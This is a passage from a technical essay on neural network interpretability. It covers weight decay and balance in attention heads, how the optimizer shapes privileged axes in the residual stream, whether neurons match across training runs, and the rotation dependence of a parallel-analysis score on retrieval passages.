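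Angles between keys therefore regain meaning in a balanced head. Let P be the product W_Qᵀ·W_K, which is the same throughout the orbit. A result of Kobayashi and colleagues implies that in a balanced head, the dot product of the keys for inputs x₁ and x₂ is x₁ᵀ·(PᵀP)^½·x₂, where ^½ is the matrix square root. This depends only on P and the inputs, so even a purist can accept it as an invariant. Weight decay thus supplies the outside reference that Rovelli's argument requires for a gauge-dependent measurement. But the network never computes the dot product of two keys, so it remains to be shown that this angle helps explain anything the head does.

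With rotary encoding, weight decay has less to fix, because each pair of coordinates can be stretched by only one factor. Minimizing the sum of squared weights sets that factor so that the pair's two query rows have the same total squared length as its two key rows. Each pair can still be rotated by any angle, but these rotations don't change the angles between keys.

Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which doesn't change when a matrix is rotated, so it doesn't favour any set of axes in the residual stream.

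Besides selecting a member of an orbit, the penalty can change what the network computes. Suppose the one-neuron network should learn a product of 1, and the loss is half the squared error plus the penalty with λ = 0.4. The best balanced setting has a product of 0.6, and with λ of 1 or more the best product is 0. In a product of matrices, the penalty similarly pushes small singular values to zero, which lowers the rank. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports this effect on the products W_Qᵀ·W_K and W_O·W_V in models of the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families, which is some evidence that the penalty acts on real attention layers as the theory predicts. Rank is invariant under GL(d), so lowering it changes what the head can compute.

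### Balance under AdamW

Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's running root mean square, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. AdamW, the usual variant, applies weight decay as a separate step.

In the one-neuron network, the gradient for a is s·b·x. The factor b appears in both the average and the root mean square, so it cancels except for its sign, and a cancels from the update to b in the same way. If a and b are both positive, Adam moves them by nearly the same amount, which leaves a − b almost constant. The decay step then shrinks a − b by the same fraction each time, so AdamW also brings this network into balance.

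For matrices, Adam treats each entry separately and the cancellation is no longer exact. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) points out that what AdamW minimizes is not obvious, since the decay isn't part of the loss. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves that if AdamW converges, it reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a limit on the largest absolute weight. This doesn't imply balance, since a limit of 5, for instance, allows both (1, 1) and (4, 0.25).

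The imbalance between W_V and W_O therefore has to be measured. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with AdamW to recall which token had been paired with another. The imbalance fell towards zero when they used weight decay, and fell faster when the decay was stronger. They found the same pattern for queries and keys.

They then examined LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters. In the first head of each layer, most rows of W_Q had about the same length as the corresponding rows of W_K. Weight decay alone would not require such close agreement, because LLaMA 2 uses rotary encoding and the argument above constrains only the total for each pair of rows. Initialization may explain part of the agreement. If W_Q and W_K start with random entries from the same distribution, their row lengths are nearly equal before training.

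For every head in the model, Kobayashi and colleagues also compared half the total squared weight with the sum of the singular values of the product. The two are equal only if the head is balanced, and they almost coincide on the plots. This comparison tests the whole balance condition, but it isn't very sensitive. In the one-neuron network, multiplying a by 1.1 and dividing b by 1.1 raises half the squared weight by only 1.8 percent.

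Kim's measurements of public models also suggest approximate balance. The angle between two keys in such a model is probably close to what it would be after balancing, but a researcher who needs the exact value should balance the head first.

### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Neither weight decay nor the architecture of an RMSNorm model with its gains absorbed favors any rotation of the stream, so one would expect its coordinates to look like those of a vector measured along randomly chosen axes.

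Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause. A privileged basis is a set of axes that architecture or training treats differently from other directions. In a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, they found that between 20 and 60 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once on a batch of text.

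They also used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. For example, a vector with 49 entries of 1, 49 of −1, one of 20 and one of −20 has a kurtosis of about 40. Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3, and the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space also have a kurtosis of 3 on average. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

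LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, because it treats the all-ones direction differently from the others and has a separate gain for each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The outliers remained, and the kurtosis was if anything higher.

Another possibility was that rounding in the computer's arithmetic made some axes better than others. They tested this by rotating the finished model, multiplying each matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, barely changed.

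They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, so its layers shared a set of axes that differed from the stream's. The other used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both models trained about as well as the original, and the stream's kurtosis was near 3 in both. But with the shared rotation, the outliers reappeared once the activations were rotated back into the layers' axes. With independent rotations, the layers' inputs showed only a slight outlier effect.

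The outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers work in the same axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam, the most axis-dependent remaining part of training, caused them, but said they had not proved it.

### Adam and the choice of axes

Adam's update depends on the choice of axes, as a single step with two weights shows. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam's first step divides each coordinate by its own size and so moves equally along both axes, in proportion to (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient has the coordinates (2.83, −1.41), and Adam moves in proportion to (1, −1) in the new axes. In the original axes, that is a move along (1.41, 0), which leaves the second weight unchanged. Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in either case.

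Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on random batches of data) commutes with rotations of the weights, just as plain gradient descent does. Shirodkar notes that Adam commutes with reorderings of the coordinates but not with changes that mix them. Adam also commutes with sign flips, because flipping a gradient's sign doesn't change its square.

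The most direct test is to change only the optimizer and keep the model and data the same. A transformer with 12 million parameters, trained with Adam on simple children's stories, ended with an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of more than 100. The same transformer trained with SGD and momentum stayed near 0 throughout, although it needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is good evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that model. But this is one small model, and training with different optimizers may produce different functions as well as different axes.

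*From Attention to Activation* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the axes. It introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running averages. The optimizer still adapts its step sizes, but in axes unrelated to those of the stored weights. This almost eliminated the outliers. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) finds that outlier coordinates appear early in pretraining and are especially common in the residual stream, which is consistent with training producing them.

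Adam also benefits from the axes it normally uses. Maes and colleagues trained several models with Adam working in randomly rotated axes. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16 percent for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96 percent for a small vision transformer. ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier, was hardly affected. Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same neuron did not harm any of the models.

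These slowdowns are consistent with the finding that models with a rotated stream train normally. In those models, Adam still worked in the axes of the stored weights, and only the relation between those axes and the stream was different.

Even for Adam, the standard axes in which the weights are stored are only a convenient choice, not the best one. For each layer, Maes and colleagues also computed the singular value decomposition of the gradient matrix, which finds the input and output directions along which the gradient is largest. GPT-2 learned faster when Adam worked in those directions than in the standard axes.

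### Muon

Some newer language models use a different optimizer, Muon, which accumulates the gradient of each weight matrix in a matrix M and updates the weights in the direction (M·Mᵀ)^(−½)·M. This direction has the same singular vectors as M, but all its nonzero singular values equal 1. Muon computes this direction only approximately.

For a rotation R, replacing M with R·M gives

(R·M·Mᵀ·Rᵀ)^(−½)·R·M = R·(M·Mᵀ)^(−½)·M,

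so the update rotates along with the weights. Shirodkar makes the same observation and adds that Muon does not respect the rescaling symmetries of ReLU and gated units. One would expect Muon to have no reason of its own to favour particular axes in the residual stream.

That prediction applies to the matrices Muon trains. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that developers usually train the embedding and the biases with Adam. Since the embedding writes to the stream, Adam could still introduce preferred axes there.

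The measurements in *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) do little to settle the question. After fine-tuning on eight benchmarks, activation kurtosis was lower with Muon than with Adam on four, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. Pretraining had already shaped the model's axes before fine-tuning began, so a clear test would compare models pretrained from scratch with each optimizer.

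The answer matters because developers now use Muon on a large scale. Moonshot AI pretrained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as further examples. A researcher who relies on preferred axes in the residual stream needs to know which optimizer the model was trained with.

### Whether a side effect can be natural

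Elhage and colleagues concluded that the preferred axes are more a side effect than something the model needs. Their experiments support this. The model with independent rotations had almost no outliers and performed as well as the original, and rotating the finished model did not reduce its performance.

Srinivas goes further in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, arguing that a privileged basis is "accidental structure" and that interpretations which rely on it are prone to failure. He thinks developers should instead constrain models during training, through smoothness requirements or the choice of architecture, to make their internals less arbitrary.

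A side effect can still be informative. Tree rings are a side effect of seasonal growth, but they reliably indicate a tree's age. Outliers also help predict how much accuracy a model will lose when engineers round its activations.

High kurtosis doesn't show that each coordinate of the stream stands for a concept, because forty very large coordinates would produce it even if the other 1,240 were no more meaningful than random directions. The outliers show that training affects particular axes, but not that those axes help to explain the computation. There is a stronger case that feed-forward units help to explain it, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately.

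Srinivas's proposal would make the pragmatist's second premise true by design. Terin's penalty is a small example, though it fixes only the scale of each unit. But engineers also have a reason to adopt methods such as OrthoAdam that remove the preferred axes, because outliers make models harder to compress.

### Whether separate runs reach the same description

The third premise is that training's preference is regular. Yao and colleagues would test this by comparing independent training runs, which requires deciding what counts as agreement between runs.

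We shouldn't expect a given coordinate of the residual stream to play the same role in two training runs. Initialization normally draws the weights from a distribution that treats all the stream's coordinates alike, so a starting network and a reordered copy are equally likely. Adam commutes with reordering, so the trained network and its reordered copy are equally likely too. At best, two runs have the same axes in a different order, possibly with some signs flipped.

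McCann (2026), in the single-author preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that they don't even have that. He compared nine public versions of Pythia-70m that differ in their random seeds. Pythia-70m is a language model with 70 million parameters and a 512-dimensional residual stream. He paired the first version with each of the others and found the orthogonal matrix R that best maps one model's activations onto the other's for the same text.

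McCann measured how far R was from the identity matrix by taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The average distance was 31.99, and a random rotation would give about √(2·512) = 32. A random reordering of the coordinates would also give about 32, so this number does little to distinguish the two. The distance from R to the nearest reordering is a better test. If the runs had the same axes in a different order, that distance would be 0, and if half the signs were also flipped, it would be about 22.6. McCann found 29.6, roughly what he expected for a random rotation.

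McCann also used sparse autoencoders to test whether features carry over from one run to another. These are small networks that reconstruct an activation by combining a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers often treat the directions as candidate features. An autoencoder from one run generally failed on another run's activations, and from the third layer on it did worse than always guessing the average activation. After he applied R, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

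If this is right, separate runs have approximately the same lengths and angles in the stream but unrelated axes. That would support measurements invariant under O(d) and count against claims about individual stream coordinates.

A good reconstruction doesn't establish that the features match, however. In McCann's smaller experiments with a two-layer transformer, the autoencoders explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A stricter check is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, which is still far from a full match.

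Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When he trained a separate autoencoder on each run, most of their feature directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers. If the runs differed by a random rotation, matching features should point in nearly unrelated directions. McCann concludes that the decoders match across runs but the encoders don't, which doesn't explain why the rotation would leave the decoder directions unchanged. The autoencoders might have started from the same random values and kept many of their initial directions, which would make them match even without any shared features.

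The fitted matrix R also gives equal weight to all 512 directions, including those in which the activations hardly vary and the fit is least certain. A few outlier axes could correspond between runs without changing the distance much. Matching the outlier coordinates directly or repeating the comparison on larger models would be a more sensitive test.

McCann also compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia training run. In one layer, the best-fitting rotation between the two steps was at a distance of 16.81 from the identity, about half the distance between separate runs. An autoencoder from the earlier step failed on the later activations, but explained 73 percent of their variance after the rotation. If this one layer of one model is typical, a probe or steering vector made early in training may stop working later even though the model still represents the same concept.

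The balance between queries and keys is a better candidate for a property shared by every run. At least in the simplified theory, weight decay drives each head towards this balance from any starting point. Once a head is balanced, the product W_Qᵀ·W_K determines all the angles between its keys. Two runs that learned the same product in the same stream coordinates would therefore have the same angles, even if their key coordinates were rotated relative to each other.

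## Claims about neurons and single coordinates

McCann's comparison of Pythia runs suggests that a coordinate of the residual stream may mean little outside the model in which someone found it. Claims about feed-forward neurons are on firmer ground, but the wording matters. Compare three of them:

- Neuron 1,234 in this layer detects dogs.
- Some neuron in this layer detects dogs.
- Coordinate 447 of the residual stream is special.

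Suppose the layer uses ReLU, so its neurons can be reordered and multiplied by positive numbers but not mixed. Reordering might move the dog detector from position 1,234 to position 17, which would make the first claim false but leave the second true. The neuron would still have the same inputs, effects and activation on every image, so only its position was arbitrary.

Rescaling a neuron doesn't affect the claim that it detects dogs if "detects" is defined sensibly. For example, if it means that dogs produce the neuron's highest activations, the claim stays true when the activations are multiplied by any positive factor. A fixed threshold, such as an activation above 5 when a dog is present, is a worse definition because halving the activations can make the claim false. In a gated layer, the factor can also be negative, and the highest activations may become the lowest, so the claim has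 to allow for either extreme.

| Claim | Reordering the neurons | Rescaling a neuron by a positive factor | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Neuron 1,234 detects dogs" | Can become false | Stays true | Stays true |
| "Some neuron in this layer detects dogs" | Stays true | Stays true | Stays true |
| "Coordinate 447 of the stream is special" | Stays true | Stays true | Can become false |

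The third claim depends on the coordinate axes even without the number. Suppose coordinate 447 is special because it reaches 20 while the others stay small. In a stream with four coordinates, the rotation from the earlier rounding example turns (20, 0, 0, 0) into (10, 10, 10, 10), so no coordinate stands out. It is still true that some direction in the stream has very large activations, but that claim doesn't depend on the axes. Adam may be why such directions tend to lie along the axes in a trained model.

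### Why the nonlinearity singles out neurons

Neurons differ from stream coordinates because of the nonlinearity. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls the group of reorderings and positive rescalings of neurons the intertwiner group of ReLU, and proves that this group determines the neuron axes.

Each neuron defines a ray from the origin along which only that neuron is active. The ReLU group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that map the set of these rays to itself. Any finite set of rays that every member of the group maps to itself contains only rays along neuron axes, in the positive or negative direction.

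An example with two neurons shows why. Multiplying the first neuron by 2, 3, 4 and so on sends the ray through (1, 1), which lies between the axes, to the rays through (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1) and so on. These rays are all different, so no finite set containing the original ray can be closed under the group. The same rescalings leave the ray through (1, 0) unchanged.

This argument depends on rescaling, so it also works for gated units but not for GELU, which allows only reordering. Swapping two GELU neurons leaves the ray through (1, 1) in place, so the symmetry group alone can't explain why a researcher should look at single GELU neurons rather than sums of them. Claims about GELU neurons are no weaker as a result, because a smaller group makes more claims invariant.

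Godfrey and colleagues offered the theorem as a possible justification for studying individual neurons, and they tested it with network dissection, a method that David Bau and collaborators introduced in 2017. The method uses images in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures and objects. For each neuron, it marks the image regions where the activation is in that neuron's top 0.5 percent. This cutoff is relative to the neuron's own activations, so the result doesn't depend on the neuron's scale. The neuron counts as interpretable if, for some concept, the marked and labelled regions overlap by more than 4 percent of their combined area, which is a lenient requirement.

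Godfrey and colleagues rotated the activations of three image classifiers by increasing amounts and counted the interpretable units after each rotation. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each block, the count fell as the rotation increased. They also trained a ResNet-50 without that ReLU. It reached 76.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its count stayed about the same under rotation. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point, rotation increased the count.

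We would expect this if the ReLU makes the neuron axes special. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so rotation could not remove as many from the modified ResNet-50. The increase in ConvNeXt is also unexplained, since rotation should make no difference if no axes were special there.

### Rotating a trained layer

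A rotation of ReLU neurons isn't a reparameterization, but later layers might still learn to compensate for one. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested this on a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92 percent accuracy. They multiplied the first layer's totals by a random orthogonal matrix before applying the ReLU, froze that layer, and retrained the later layers on the same data. They then did the same to each later layer in turn.

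Retraining did not undo the damage. The error rose about as much as it did when they replaced the same layers with random, untrained weights, and it was worse in deeper layers. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also raised the error significantly. In a similar earlier test that included a control, Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer by either a random rotation or a random member of the ReLU group, then retrained the later layers for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The ReLU group transformations reduced accuracy much less than the rotations did.

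These results depend on freezing the rotated layer. If it could also learn, its weights could absorb the inverse rotation and restore the original network exactly. The experiments therefore show that a trained layer's features are useful in combination with the places where its ReLUs cut off, and that a random rotation separates the two. They don't show that a network has trouble learning with a rotation inserted before its ReLUs. The residual stream has no ReLU cutoffs, which is why Elhage and colleagues could rotate it in a finished model with almost no loss of performance.

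### Whether separate networks share neurons

A set of axes can matter in one network even if another network would learn a different set. Researchers have compared neurons across training runs since at least 2015, when *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues) matched them one to one, one to many and in groups. One-to-one matching tests whether two networks have the same neurons in a different order.

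Brown and colleagues tested whether two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. They reordered one network's neurons so that paired neurons correlated as strongly as possible on the same images. If order were the only difference, the average correlation would be 1. It was well below 1 for pairs of ResNet20 image classifiers, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed it. In all but the narrowest networks, trained pairs had a lower average correlation than untrained pairs.

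Earlier work had suggested that wide networks do have matching neurons. When two networks are wide enough, reordering the neurons of one to match the other and then averaging their weights produces a network that performs almost as well as the originals. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also worked better in wider networks without the reordering, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Much of the earlier result therefore seems to come from wide networks' tolerance of noise, so a successful average is weak evidence that the neurons match.

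Godfrey and colleagues found more agreement with a different test, stitching. They joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a connecting layer and trained only that connection. Their networks were about 91.3 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. An unrestricted linear connection lost almost no accuracy, and one that could only reorder and rescale neurons lost under 10 percentage points at all but one layer. *Relative Representations* (2024) cites these symmetries as a theoretical explanation for why networks with different starting weights develop similar representations. The stitching results suggest that the symmetries are a large part of the explanation, but the remaining loss shows that one network's neurons aren't simply reordered and rescaled copies of the other's.

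A low correlation can still be higher than chance. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compared networks with a measure that can match one neuron partly to several others, so the networks may have different widths. They then gradually rotated the axes and tested whether the match got worse. Suppose two networks each have the same two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, so the best match has a correlation of 1. If we rotate one network's activations by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes both neurons equally and the best correlation falls to 0.71. If the two networks' axes were unrelated, rotation would on average make no difference to the match.

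They compared early and late layers of two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet20 and VGG16, trained from different starting weights and on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The axes matched better than chance across all of these differences. Brown and colleagues asked instead whether the match was close to perfect. Both findings can be right if training makes some kinds of neuron more likely without fixing the whole set.

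Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to brains. They report that axes are consistent between individual people or animals, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and artificial networks that process the same kind of input. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring, and improve generalization under biologically realistic constraints. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so the strength of the agreement is hard to judge.

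In a follow-up, *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested whether the shared axes help performance. They trained 180 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs each. Each network learned to classify images while also making one layer's axes either as similar as possible to those of an already trained reference network or as different as possible. The networks trained to match the reference were more accurate at every layer tested (p < 0.0001 for each), and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

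The design doesn't separate the axes from the information they carry. A network that imitates the neurons of a trained reference network also picks up the useful features that network learned, and a network that must avoid those neurons may have to avoid the features too. A better control would reward networks for matching a randomly rotated copy of the reference, which contains the same information along different axes.

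Most of these studies use small image classifiers, and Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, criticize research on the question for typically examining a handful of models and one dataset. There may be a practical way to make neurons match across networks. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights, the later neurons matched much better, both in ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer on ImageNet. They suggest that the residual stream carries the axes of the early blocks forward. If so, language models that share a frozen embedding and first few layers might not show the unrelated stream axes that McCann found in separate Pythia runs.

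### A definite neuron with no single meaning

Invariance determines whether a neuron is a well-defined object, but it doesn't determine whether the neuron stands for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argues that a privileged basis favors features that line up with neurons, but that features often don't line up with them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. No allowed reparameterization would split it into a cat neuron and a car neuron.

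A network can benefit from neurons like this when it has more features to represent than neurons. Suppose that a layer has two ReLU neurons and that each image contains a dog, a tree or a car, but never two of them. The layer could represent the three cases as follows:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover all three. ReLU(h₁ − h₂) is 1 only for dogs, ReLU(h₂ − h₁) is 1 only for trees, and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) is 1 only for cars. However, an image with both a dog and a tree would give the same h₁ and h₂ as a car.

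In this example, "neuron 1 responds to dogs" is true, and it stays true under reordering and rescaling if we say "some neuron" instead of "neuron 1". The same holds for "neuron 1 responds to cars", which a researcher who looked only at dog pictures would miss. To claim that a neuron detects dogs, a researcher has to check what else activates it. This is an empirical question that a purist and a pragmatist would answer in the same way.

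The same distinction applies to whole layers, where an activation function can privilege some directions without the activations clustering around them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) presents a way to test whether activations cluster near those directions after training.

### A statistic that depends on stream coordinates

Few researchers would mistake coordinate 447 for a concept without further evidence, but dependence on coordinates is harder to notice inside a statistical procedure. Karasan found such a dependence in a method for estimating how many dimensions a set of activations occupies.

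In question answering with retrieved documents, one scoring method uses a model's activations to estimate whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. It finds the main directions in which the passage's activations vary, selects how many to keep, and measures how much of the answer's activations lies in the space spanned by the kept directions. A high score means the passage probably contains the evidence.

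The method uses parallel analysis to decide how many directions to keep. It first computes the covariance matrix S of the activations, whose eigenvalues are the variances along the main directions. It then shuffles each coordinate separately across the tokens, which keeps each coordinate's values but breaks the relations between coordinates. After 50 shuffles, it keeps the first direction if its variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the largest variance from each shuffle. It compares the second direction's variance with the second-largest shuffled variances in the same way, and so on, and stops at the first direction that fails.

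Suppose a passage has 192 tokens whose activations have two coordinates, and half the activations are (2, 0) and half are (−2, 0). All the variation is along the first coordinate, with a variance of 4. Shuffling that coordinate only reorders its values, so every shuffled version also has a largest variance of exactly 4. The real variance doesn't exceed this, so the method keeps no directions.

Rotating the activations by 45 degrees turns them into (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, −1.41). The variance along the main direction is still 4, but each coordinate now has a variance of 2. Shuffling removes most of the correlation between the coordinates, so the 95th percentile of the largest shuffled variance is only about 2.3, and the method now keeps one direction.

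In general, the average covariance matrix after shuffling contains only the diagonal of S, which holds the variances of the coordinates. A rotation changes that diagonal but not the eigenvalues of S. Karasan proves that rotating the main direction onto an axis always makes the method keep nothing. A rotation that gives every coordinate the same variance can make it keep more.

The proof gives a conservative lower bound on the difference between these two counts. In a typical case with 896 coordinates and 192 tokens, the bound guarantees a difference only if the main direction accounts for at least about 32 percent of the total variance, which held in 182 of 1,200 passages. Another example covers LayerNorm models, where rotations must preserve the all-ones vector. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) have the same length and the same sum, so an allowed rotation maps one to the other.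 With at least 40 tokens, the count is 0 for activations along the first vector and 1 for activations along the second.

### Why better shuffling can't fix it

One might hope to repair the method with a different kind of shuffling. Karasan proves that this is impossible if the comparison data come only from the activations themselves and have to meet three requirements:

1. Each coordinate keeps exactly the same set of values.
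2. Rotating the activations and then generating comparison data gives the same distribution as generating the data and then rotating them.
3. The comparison data have a different covariance matrix from the original.

The first two requirements rule out the third. A suitable rotation can make any direction the first coordinate. The first requirement then preserves the values along that direction, and the second ensures that they are still preserved after rotating back to the original axes. The comparison data therefore have the same values as the original data along every direction. This is possible only if they contain the same activation vectors in a different order, and reordering whole vectors doesn't change their covariance.

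The rotated example shows the conflict. The variance is 2 along each axis and 4 along the diagonal. The variance along the diagonal equals 2 plus the covariance of the two coordinates, so the covariance is 2. Shuffling was supposed to remove this covariance, but any procedure that preserves all three variances must also preserve it.

A researcher therefore has to drop at least one requirement. Shuffling each coordinate separately violates the second, and shuffling whole vectors violates the third. Using random data from a normal distribution with the same total variance, spread equally in all directions, violates only the first. The theorem applies to RMSNorm models, which allow every rotation, but Karasan doesn't extend it to the smaller group of transformations that LayerNorm allows.

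### How much the measurements changed

Karasan tested the full scoring method on five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen3-0.6B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Pythia-1B. The questions came from three datasets, on company filings (FinanceBench), scientific papers (QASPER) and general knowledge (HotpotQA). Each question had one passage with the evidence and a matching one without it. He rotated each model's residual stream in five ways and confirmed that the output tokens stayed the same and the token scores differed only by rounding error. Five models, three datasets and five rotations give 75 comparisons, each covering 100 passages.

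| Measurement | Median over 75 comparisons | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Passages whose number of directions changed | 79% | 59–100% |
| Passages whose classification changed | 26% | 0–44% |
| Questions where the two passages swapped order | 10% | 2–24% |

The number of directions often changed, but not by much. The median was 39 before rotation and 37 after, and the median change was 2. The changes in classification matter more, since someone using the method would act on them.

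Shuffling is random, so some disagreement would occur even without a rotation. To measure it, Karasan repeated the analysis with new random shuffles on the original activations of the four RMSNorm models. The number of directions changed for a median of 6 percent of passages, and none of the 1,200 classifications changed.

The full method divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before the analysis, a step that also depends on the axes. In another control, Karasan left this step out and used the same shuffles before and after a single rotation of each model. The eigenvalues of S were then unchanged apart from rounding error, but the number of directions still changed in 1,141 of 1,200 passages, so the comparison data must have caused the change.

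This control doesn't explain the 26 percent of classifications that changed, because those came from the full method. Dividing by the standard deviations gives every coordinate the same variance, which removes the mechanism in the two-coordinate example. The remaining instability may come from the division itself, which changes the eigenvalues differently in each set of axes, or from subtler effects of the shuffling, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

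The 26 percent figure may also somewhat overstate the problem in practice, because Karasan chose the classification threshold on the original model and kept it after the rotation. Someone who received the rotated model would probably choose a new threshold. Some instability would remain, because the swapped passages don't depend on a threshold and they affected a median of 10 percent of questions.

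### Scores that don't depend on the axes

Karasan compared the method with two scores that use only dot products between tokens' activations, which rotation doesn't change. One keeps the fewest main directions that together account for 90 percent of the variance. The other keeps all the directions but weights each by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the variance along that direction and ρ is a tenth of the average variance. A direction with average variance gets a weight of about 0.91, and one with a tenth of the average gets 0.5.

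After rotation, neither score changed by more than about 0.00000005. Both also separated the passages about as well as the original method, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with evidence scores higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The median AUROC was 0.703 for the original method, 0.697 for the 90 percent rule and 0.712 for the weighted score. The average log-probability that the model assigned to the answer's tokens, which can be computed without activations, had a median AUROC of 0.689. The weighted score beat the original method in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but the advantage was small enough to be chance.

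These results cover small models and one task. Karasan used structured rotations for the RMSNorm models. These rotations tend to spread variance evenly across the coordinates, so the typical drop from 39 directions to 37 may not hold for other rotations. Neither limitation affects the theorem or the fact that the count depends on the axes.

The number of dimensions that a set of activations occupies doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so there is no reason for an estimate of it to depend on them. A pragmatist could reply that the axes of a trained model aren't arbitrary, since training places unusually large activations on some of them. But here those large activations make the estimate worse. When most of the variance lies along one axis, shuffling preserves it, so the method may fail to count the most important direction, as it did with the activations (2, 0) and (−2, 0).

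## Claims about angles and norms

No rotation of the residual stream changes the dot products in Karasan's replacement scores. At other reading points, reparameterizations can change dot products, along with angles and lengths.

Researchers usually report an angle by its cosine, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) show how much it can change:

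| Change of coordinates | Resulting vectors | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | 45° |
| Stretch the second axis tenfold | (1, 0) and (1, 10) | 0.10 | 84° |
| Stretch the first axis tenfold | (10, 0) and (10, 1) | 0.995 | 6° |
| Quarter-turn | (0, 1) and (−1, 1) | 0.71 | 45° |

Every other rotation or reflection also leaves the cosine at 0.71, as does multiplying both vectors by the same positive number. Stretching can change right angles too. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but stretching the first axis tenfold raises it to 0.98.

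### Where angles survive

Whether a claim about angles is invariant therefore depends on the group of reparameterizations allowed at the point where the vectors are read. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, reparameterizations can only rotate, reflect and (very nearly) rescale all the vectors together, which leaves the cosines between them unchanged. The same is true in a LayerNorm model once the researcher subtracts each vector's mean.

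The answer changes just after the normalization's gains, where each coordinate has an arbitrary scale. Claims about the same layer can therefore differ in whether they are invariant, depending on whether a researcher reads the stream before or after the gains. The final hidden vector of an untied model has the same problem, and dividing out the final gains solves it.

We can apply any map in GL(d_head) to an attention head's value vectors without changing the network's function, as long as we apply the inverse map in the output matrix. Such a map can give two vectors any angle between 0 and 180 degrees, unless they lie along the same line. A claim that two value vectors are parallel is therefore invariant, but a claim that they are nearly parallel depends on the parameterization.

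Feed-forward units with GELU activations can only be reordered, which preserves every cosine between activation vectors. ReLU units can also be rescaled, which can change cosines but preserves right angles. Because ReLU activations are never negative, two activation vectors have a dot product of zero only if no unit is active in both, and rescaling can't make an inactive unit active.

### Cosine similarity before language models

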